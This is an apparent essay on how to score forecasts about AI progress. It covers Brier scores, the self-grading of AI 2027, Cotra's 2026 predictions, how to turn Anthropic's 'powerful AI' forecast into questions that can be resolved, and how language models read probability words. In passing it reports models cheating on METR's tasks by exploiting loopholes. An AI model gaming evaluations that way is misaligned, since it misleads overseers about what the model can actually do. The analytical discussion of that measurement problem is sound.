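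The score is approximate. If respondents gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore took the chance after five and a half years to be 10%. A straight line between the two points would give about 24%. If AI had achieved the task by then, the squared error would be 0.81 under his rule and 0.58 using the straight line. The verdicts on which tasks AI had achieved were also uncertain, and Levermore was 90% confident that the true number lay between 7 and 15.

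He also scored only one of the survey's two framings. Respondents who were asked to name a year thought AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years, but those who were asked how likely this was within ten years gave it a 27.5% chance. Ten years was the shortest period in the second framing, and it did not end until 2026. The two framings may well get different scores, even though they covered the same tasks and were put to the same kind of respondent.

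### Exact chances of loosely described tasks

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, published ten forecasts in January 2026. In each of five areas, she named a task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August:

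| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
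| Designing games | Make a two-hour game as good as the trashiest ones on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as a named favourite | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal | Ambiguous |

So far this fits Cotra's probabilities fairly well. If they were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. But Cotra thinks AI is reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted, because it had come this far with several months left.

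The doubtful verdicts make a large difference to her score. AI systems had proved or disproved more than a dozen open mathematical conjectures, but people told her that AI could not yet explain such work well enough to write the paper unaided. She still considers the forecast beaten "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. If the year had ended in August, with the game counted as done and the video as not done, her Brier score would be 0.10 if the party counts and the paper doesn't, and 0.22 in the reverse case. Lower scores are better, so 0.10 is good and 0.22 is close to what guessing would give.

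Her choice of 80% and 20% hardly matters by comparison. If neither the party nor the paper counts, she scores 0.160 with those numbers and 0.163 with 75% and 25%. Exact probabilities can't make up for disagreement about how to define the task, as with the British forecast about automated cyber attacks.

Cotra's wording could also confuse readers. She writes that the Pokémon forecast seems to have been "falsified" because AI has done the task, although she had given AI an 80% chance of doing it. She means that AI has passed the milestone, but someone skimming the article might think her forecast was wrong.

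Cotra used two AI models to help with the grading, and they gave different answers about the birthday party. One answer was that an AI had probably organised such a party without anyone documenting it, and the other was that this had not happened. Cotra favoured the second answer but left the verdict open.

She also admits to a bias that affects any attempt to forecast AI with clear criteria. She picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. An Olympiad problem, for example, has a correct answer, which makes it easier both to score the forecast and to train the model. Organising a wedding takes months of negotiation with caterers and relatives, and success is harder to judge. A list of precise forecasts may therefore make AI seem to be advancing faster than it is across work as a whole.

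### Too fast or too slow?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews the 18 months up to October 2026 and concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute has also written that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Todd acknowledges that the figures he gave in March 2025 for the end of 2026 were too low as well.

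The superforecasters' poor results are a reason not to rely on a general forecasting record when judging predictions about AI. They earned the title on geopolitical questions, where it is often right to assume that little will change within a few months. That assumption produces poor forecasts when a benchmark score doubles in a year.

Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were "only a little" too optimistic. But his own rule of thumb allows for a larger error: he says you would have done well to assume that what they predicted for six months' time would take six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. It can be hard to say when such a prediction came true, as with Amodei's forecast about 90% of code, so the size of the leaders' error also depends on how Todd read their words.

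### Hits, misses and partial hits

Forecasts without probabilities usually receive a verdict, such as "partial", instead of a numerical score. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, ends with predictions for the next year, and its authors grade the previous year's. They try to name an event, a threshold and a deadline in each prediction, never edit the original wording, and publish a reason for each verdict. They warn readers to treat "partial" verdicts with suspicion because they grade their own predictions.

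The State of AI Report graded the ten predictions made in 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. Across all its editions, the report has graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Partial hits were rarer before 2025, accounting for only eight of the 59 earlier predictions.

By the conjunction rule, a prediction that joins two claims is true only if both are, so some of these "partial" verdicts are generous because they give credit for the easier half. One prediction was that a film made with significant use of AI would win major audience praise *and* spark a backlash. An AI short film won a public vote and a cinema chain then declined to show it after a backlash, but the graders found no broad acclaim. Another prediction was that opposition to data centres would sweep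 the US *and* sway certain elections in 2026. The opposition became a campaign issue, but the graders found no effect on the results.

Loose wording can also make a forecast count as fully correct. According to the State of AI Report, the prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier on "a major leaderboard" came true because Kimi K3 reached first place on a web development ranking. The graders add that it led on one kind of task, not overall. They applied the wording fairly, but a reader of the original prediction may have expected a broader lead.

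The authors gave no probabilities, so their overall hit rate of 48% doesn't show whether they are good forecasters. If they thought each prediction had an even chance, they were almost perfectly calibrated, but if they thought each had an 80% chance, they were badly overconfident.

Some graders also use "on track" for events that have not happened yet. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from *Situational Awareness*, an essay that forecast general AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. An "on track" verdict depends on the path the grader expects events to take, so someone who expects a late obstacle would grade the same evidence differently. The scorecard partly addresses this by listing in advance what evidence would reverse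 each verdict.

### *AI 2027* grades itself

We can't tell from these records whether numbers or words work better, because the forecasters, questions and graders all differ. The scores are also on different scales, such as a Brier score of 0.19 and a hit rate of 48%. None of these projects had the same people forecast the same AI events in both forms. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, because the same authors wrote both numbers and prose about the same period and then graded both. They complained that claims about the future are often vague, and they tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible".

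In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the part of its story *AI 2027* that was set in 2025. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the numbers had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions made in prose, which it calls "qualitative", were on pace.

The results behind the 65% varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the $18 billion in the story. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, whereas the story had a leading company worth that much in June. On SWE-bench Verified, the authors expected a score of 85% by the middle of the year, but the best score they found was 74.5%.

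The average also depends on how the authors combined these results. They averaged within categories first and then across them, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and they consider those predictions less informative. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

#### A three-month lag is hard to see in prose

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The story begins in April 2025, so it covers about nine months of that year. If events moved at 65% of the story's pace, by the end of December they had reached the story's position at about the end of September, a lag of three months. The prose comes under headings such as "Mid 2025" and "Late 2025", and a passage about unreliable but useful AI agents would fit either September or December. Fair graders could therefore find the prose "on pace" and the numbers behind.

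This is a weakness of the prose, because readers mainly wanted to know how fast AI would progress, and they can't learn that from a description that fits both dates.

#### Were the authors kinder to their prose?

They judge several passages by their general point rather than their exact wording. For example, the story described coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They concede that this wasn't especially common, but count the passage as fairly accurate because people did use agents more autonomously.

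Readers of the AI Futures Project post raised other objections. One gave a B or B minus to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", noting that the story didn't define the word. The reader had expected models to learn from the news every day or week. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, replied that the story introduces continual learning only in early 2027. This is a good answer, but it means readers need the later chapters to know what the earlier one predicted.

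Another reader questioned the claim that AI's ability to help with biological weapons was "on track". The claim was based on OpenAI and Anthropic having moved to higher safety levels. But Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out needing the higher level. Like OpenAI's statement about Astra, this is compatible with a low probability. The reader added that there was much less evidence that AI helps with practical laboratory work or helps experts.

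A third objection compares the story's prose with a graph its authors published in April 2025. The prose describes Agent-1, the story's model for late 2025, as good at many things and great at helping with AI research. On the graph, Agent-1 seemed to need to complete tasks of between a week and a month with 80% reliability, and no public model came close. The reader asked how the passages about Agent-1 could be mostly correct if Agent-1 did not exist yet. The question is fair, because existing models could fit the prose description even though the graph ruled them out.

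But the authors had room for judgment with numbers too. Their original graph of task lengths contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as on that graph, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the model they had meant to show, and either could count as the forecast. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), put the best SWE-bench Verified score in August 2025 at 80%, while the authors put it at 74.5%. The difference may arise because companies publish several scores for a model, depending on how much computing it uses. The forecast of 85% didn't specify which score to use.

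#### Were the prose predictions easier?

Some of the predictions were clearly easy. One long passage describes how companies train a model to predict text and then to follow a written specification. The authors admit that this was already true when they published it and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one". Counting such passages as successes makes the prose look more accurate than it was.

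In the clearest miss among the prose predictions, the story put other companies three to nine months behind the leader. The authors now think the gap is two months at most. They could have counted the prediction as a success if it had said only that rivals were "not far behind", without giving a number.

A footnote also helped in judging another prediction, that AI in everyday use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The footnote limited the prediction to behaviour that users did not deliberately provoke. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but users had partly provoked it, so the authors left open whether the prediction had failed.

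Prose forecasts can also fail when they make bold predictions. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called the mid-2026 section of *AI 2027* "more of a miss". That section has China's government merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to acquiring computing power. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead think they would have heard if this had happened. Users of Manifold's prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* at one point gave only a 9% chance that the Chinese Communist Party would nationalise AI research. They gave a 62% chance to a shift in the "mainstream narrative" about AI, which is much harder to judge.

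The failed prediction had no numbers, but it named an actor and an action, so the people who made it could see that it was wrong. This counts against the idea that graders will accept any prediction written in prose.

#### Did it matter that they graded themselves?

People who want to be taken seriously as forecasters have a reason to grade themselves leniently, but this can't explain the gap by itself, because the same people graded the numbers fairly strictly. They chose 65% as their headline figure when they could have defended 75% or 84%. Self-grading probably matters in combination with vague wording, since they could give themselves the benefit of the doubt only where the wording was unclear.

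Outsiders haven't consistently judged AI 2027 more harshly than its own authors have. *Checking in on AI-2027* found the mid-2025 projections remarkably close, but *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), written three and a half months after the forecast was published, found that AI agents were behind. The two reviews date from different times, so neither directly tests whether the authors judged their own forecasts fairly.

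Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, the 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*, has been assessed even less formally. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years, in a post introducing *AI 2027*, which he co-authored. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in 2021, but "basically reasonable" is vague enough to allow for that error and many others.

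#### The regrade and what people made of it

In their August update, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace to roughly 70–90%. Part of the rise is real, because AI companies' revenue grew very quickly in 2026. But they also removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench Verified, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Dropping forecasts whose dates have passed makes sense when measuring current speed, but it means the new figure is not directly comparable with the old 65%.

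Their biggest error concerned public attention to AI, which they had measured with an opinion survey. The survey showed no increase, but they think AI is much more prominent than a year earlier and wonder if they should have chosen a better measure. They may be right, but questioning the measure only after a miss gives a forecaster some of the same room to explain away errors that vague wording does. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had also expected public concern to rise more than it did.

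The measure that probably matters most for the story is how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. The blog Second Thoughts reported that this speed-up was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this misread their figure, and the blog's author added corrections. Suppose the story had AI making researchers 30% faster in April 2025 and 50% faster by December, but its authors later decided that the true figures were 10% and 30%. AI would have improved by 20 points, as they expected, but the measured pace would be zero because AI had only reached the story's starting level by December. Lifland added to the confusion by writing that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, when he apparently meant 17% *as fast*.

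The 65% headline figure changed meaning as it spread. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) described it as progress "toward AGI" at two thirds of the expected pace. The figure was an average across indicators such as revenue, valuations and benchmark scores, none of which measures the distance to general AI. The article, published in April 2026, also reported that the forecasters now expected AGI later. But on 2 April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved their forecasts for the automation of coding earlier, with Kokotajlo's median going from late 2029 to mid-2028.

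## How can a prose forecast be turned into one that can be scored?

Many disputes about *AI 2027* arose because graders had to decide what a passage meant after they knew what had happened. Forecasters can avoid this by rewriting a prediction as an exact question before the deadline. For example, *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* recommends asking whether NASA's temperature data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record, instead of whether the year will be "especially hot". The new question may not mean quite the same thing, though, because an especially hot year could still rank second.

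### Converting Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. It wrote that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. When Anthropic announced the recommendations on its website, it wrote instead that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported that Dario Amodei expected such systems to "reach consumers as early as next year".

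These are four different forecasts, so a scorer first has to choose one. The website's sentence is a good choice because it gives the narrowest dates and avoids "could".

**Event.** Anthropic lists four properties that powerful AI will have, so a system presumably needs all of them:

- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
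- It can use every interface available to a person doing digital work.
- It can reason through complex tasks on its own for "hours, days, or even weeks".
- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

This is more detailed than most forecasts about AI, but it leaves a lot undefined. For example, there is no Nobel Prize in computer science, mathematics or engineering. A system that works alone for three hours meets the third property on one reading but not on another. "Emerge" could mean that a company has built the system, announced it or put it on sale. A scorer could require that outsiders have been able to test the system, since nobody can check a secret one.

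**Deadline.** "Early 2027" could end on 31 March or 30 June, and the submission's "2027" lasts until 31 December. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic has reported, that length would grow nearly fivefold between 31 March and 31 December. I use 31 March below. An earlier arrival should count as a success, because the forecast mattered mainly as a warning of how soon powerful AI might come.

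Anthropic gave no probability. Four days later, Amodei gave a 70–80% probability of Nobel-level models by March 2029, so his probability for March 2027 was presumably lower. Readers could assign a number themselves, as they did for intelligence reports, but it would be better to ask Anthropic while the outcome is still unknown.

**Measure, judge and edge cases.** The scorer still has to decide what evidence counts, who assesses it and what happens if something goes wrong. Here are two defensible versions:

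| | Test version | Panel version |
|---|---|---|
| Event by 31 March 2027 | An AI system can complete week-long software tasks | An AI system has all four of Anthropic's properties |
| Measure | A time horizon of at least 40 hours: the system succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long | Nine leading scientists, mathematicians and engineers try the system on their own research for a month |
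| Judge | METR, in its published results | A majority of the nine |
| Edge cases | Cheating counts as failure; if METR stops publishing, a named second tester takes over | If the panel can't get access to a system, it doesn't count |

The panel resembles the "resolution council" proposed in *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), which would use its own judgment to resolve questions when no other source has the answer.

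The two versions could easily resolve differently. If a system could write software for a week but couldn't plan a biology experiment, the test version would resolve as "yes" and the panel version as "no". The reverse would happen if a system helped the panel make discoveries but kept cheating on METR's tasks.

The test version leaves out most of what Anthropic meant by powerful AI, including the comparison with Nobel laureates and the control of physical equipment. The panel version keeps more of it, but forecasters also have to predict the panel's standards. One member might compare the system with her best work and another with what he does in an average week. A different panel of nine might also reach a different verdict.

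Each version also needs its own probability, because a number that readers take from the original sentence may not apply to the question that replaces it. Anthropic could, without contradicting itself, have given the test version 80% and the panel version 40%. If a scorer instead read the original sentence as 65% and used that for both, and the test version resolved as "yes" and the panel version as "no", the squared errors would be 0.12 and 0.42. With Anthropic's own probabilities, they would be 0.04 and 0.16.

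### When a measure drifts or breaks

The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini notes that people say AI will be "as smart as PhDs" but not that it will pass Berkeley's PhD qualifying exam, because the claim about the exam can be proven wrong. However, an AI could pass the exam and still be a poor researcher, so the result might not settle the argument that prompted the forecast.

*Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" and "spurious resolutions" among the ways a technical question can miss what its author wanted to know. Anthropic's fourth property could have this problem. A program that sends one command to a laboratory robot arguably controls laboratory equipment, but nobody would call it powerful AI.

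Even a well-chosen measure can give conflicting results. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The two higher figures would have resolved the test version as "yes" nine months before its deadline, while the lowest would have left it open. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure is cautious, but it may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding a loophole instead of doing the task. Someone writing the question in March 2025 could easily have overlooked the need for a rule on cheating, yet that rule mattered more than whether the threshold was 20 hours or 60.

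Some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark used in several of the forecasts described earlier, reject correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found this flaw in at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. If a model solved every problem but those tests all rejected its answers, it would score only about 84%, which is below the scores that the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* had forecast for 2025. Some of the problems had also appeared in models' training data, which can raise a score without any gain in ability. A forecaster could therefore have been right about AI's programming skill and wrong about the score, or the reverse.

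A scorer can specify in advance which version of the test will be used and, after such a discovery, still score the question as written. The scorer can also publish a separate judgment on whether the result reflects what the forecaster meant, so that readers can see when the score and the judgment differ.

Small ambiguities can also survive careful drafting. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8% for the same question. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. The ambiguity made more difference than the choice of AI system.

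### Asking several small questions

In 2020, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed question clusters, which are sets of small, exact questions that together help answer a large one. A cluster for powerful AI might include questions about METR's time horizon, a week-long laboratory experiment that an AI runs without help, and a major discovery that scientists credit mainly to an AI. No single answer would settle whether powerful AI had arrived, but a cluster covers more of the concept than one test does and can still be useful if one measure fails.

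Anthropic's submission contains a forecast that could join the cluster. It projected that training a single leading model would require computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts by 2027. Power use is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is only indirect evidence of powerful AI. Companies might build the computing clusters and still not achieve powerful AI, or achieve it with less electricity.

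In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find informative questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions about the debate over AI risk. A conditional tree links such questions so that people can say how each answer would change their probability for the larger question.

Suppose someone gives powerful AI a 40% chance. She would raise this to 70% if an AI ran the laboratory experiment and lower it to 30% if none did. For her forecasts to be consistent, she must give the experiment a 25% chance, because 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%. Learning the experiment's outcome would reduce her expected Brier score for the powerful AI forecast from 0.24 to 0.21. If the answer to a question about power use would change her forecast only to 42% or 39%, learning it would leave the expected score at almost 0.24, however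 easy the question was to resolve.

People still have to decide how much each answer in a cluster should count. Three "yes" answers may all result from the same technical advance, so treating them as independent evidence would make people too confident. People could also disagree about the large question after every small one has resolved. If they write down in advance how each answer would change their minds, they can at least find out where they disagree.

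AI systems could make large clusters easier to forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) points out that ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast but feasible for a machine. He also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. They have probably improved since, but the experts he spoke to still thought they were worse than the best human forecasters at these questions.

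### Can language models put numbers on words?

Most published forecasts will never be rewritten as exact questions, so one option is to have a language model score the prose itself. The model would have to find each forecast, work out the probability it implies and check what happened.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, ten times each, what probability each of 11 expressions stands for, then compared the answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz collected. Overall, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do and gave almost the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

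But the models gave most of the other words higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. A forecast of "possible" therefore has a squared error of 0.24 with the models' number and 0.40 with the human one if the event happens, and 0.26 and 0.14 if it doesn't. The models also treated opposites more symmetrically, as their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people. There was weak evidence that the models' upward shift was larger for negative words such as "unlikely".

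Petridis and his colleagues also checked whether the models were consistent. They gave each one a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. On average, the final number differed from the original by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 27.7 for Llama3-8B, a small model. A model that always answered 50 would be off by about 25, and four of the 19 models did worse. Asking for an explanation usually made the answers steadier but did not remove the upward shift. It also caused some strange mistakes, such as when one model gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was judging how likely the question's text was to occur in normal writing.

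For common words, a scorer could avoid these problems by using a table of human averages. A model would be more useful for phrases that no table covers, such as Marcus's "wouldn't be shocked". In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a task closer to this, having it extract claims from answers to factual questions and rate how certain each sounded. On 100 answers, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with labels the researchers assigned by hand.

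The rank correlation of 0.92 is encouraging, but the answers were short and came from a model trained to use a small set of hedges. The correlation also measures only how well GPT-5 ordered the answers, so it would be the same if every rating were ten points too high, although the Brier scores would change.

Models are also poor at describing how uncertain an estimate is. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of probabilities and asked them to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how uncertain the estimate was. Models scored higher, up to a maximum of 1, if their stronger phrases went with higher values and they used the full range of phrases. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood and the next best model 0.78, but none scored above 0.40 on uncertainty. GPT-5.4's uncertainty score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 under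 a different measure of uncertainty, still far below its likelihood score. A model that summarises forecasts should therefore keep the original numbers beside its words.

Forecasts written by a model need their own conversion from words to numbers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, fitted a number to each of GPT-4o's expressions of probability, based on whether its answers to science questions were correct. "Almost certain" came out at 0.68, compared with 0.92 for people, and "very likely" at 0.36, compared with 0.85. These numbers measure how reliable GPT-4o was when it used the words. A reader who takes its "very likely" to mean 85% may trust it far too much, even if GPT-4o would interpret the phrase correctly in a forecast written by a person.

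### When the model has its own opinion

Petridis and his colleagues cite an experiment by Belem and her co-authors in which language models gave the same expression of uncertainty a higher probability when it came with a statement they believed than with one they thought false. People also let their beliefs affect how they read such expressions, but the effect was much larger in the models. The dispute over whether readers of intelligence reports had attributed their own opinions to the writers was about the same problem.

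The bias is a particular problem when scoring old forecasts, because the model's training data may include the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster calls 100 events "likely" and 70 of them happen. If the model assigns 70% to every "likely", the Brier score is 0.21. If the outcomes in its training data lead it to assign 75% to the events that happened and 65% to the others, the score improves to 0.17, even though the forecasts are the same.

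A scorer can reduce this problem by replacing the event with a neutral placeholder before asking about the wording, but that removes context that may affect what the author meant. The scorer can also use a model whose training ended before the outcome was known. The model's readings might still favour plausible-sounding forecasts, so the scorer should compare a sample of them with readings by people who have not seen the outcomes.

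### Scoring published predictions automatically

According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the AI forecasting company Preseen is trying to automate the scoring of news pundits' track records to decide which pundits its own forecasts should take into account. The article gives no error rate for this scoring.

Bosse and colleagues have published error rates for their system, but it writes its own questions instead of extracting forecasts from prose. They estimate that about 96% of its questions are unambiguous and verifiable, and that it resolves about 95% correctly. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 91% of its questions have neither. The system would probably make more errors on a pundit's column, because it would also have to decide which sentences are forecasts and what the pundit meant by them.

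A few misjudged outcomes can distort a comparison between forecasters. Suppose a calibrated forecaster always says 90%. Her expected Brier score is 0.09, but it worsens to 0.12 if the scoring system misjudges 5% of outcomes at random. The same error rate barely affects a calibrated forecaster who always says 60%, whose score stays at about 0.24. Automatic scoring would therefore make confident experts look worse than they are, unless people check the cases that hurt their scores most.

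The system could also distort the results by missing forecasts. If it finds "will" and "probably" but overlooks "could", it leaves out the vaguest statements, as the researchers did in the first Canadian intelligence study. A published track record should therefore include the number of statements the system found but could not score, and an estimate of how many it missed.

Models may also be able to judge a forecast before its outcome is known. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, used models to look for 60 patterns of reasoning in the explanations that tournament forecasters wrote. Across more than 55,000 forecasts, these patterns predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts better than traditional signs of skill did, but past accuracy was still a better guide to who the best forecasters were.

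This could help with predictions about the 2040s, which nobody can score yet. But the explanations came from people who were answering precise questions with numbers, and the same patterns may not identify good forecasts in an essay about powerful AI. Authors who knew which patterns led to a high rating could also use them without forecasting any better.
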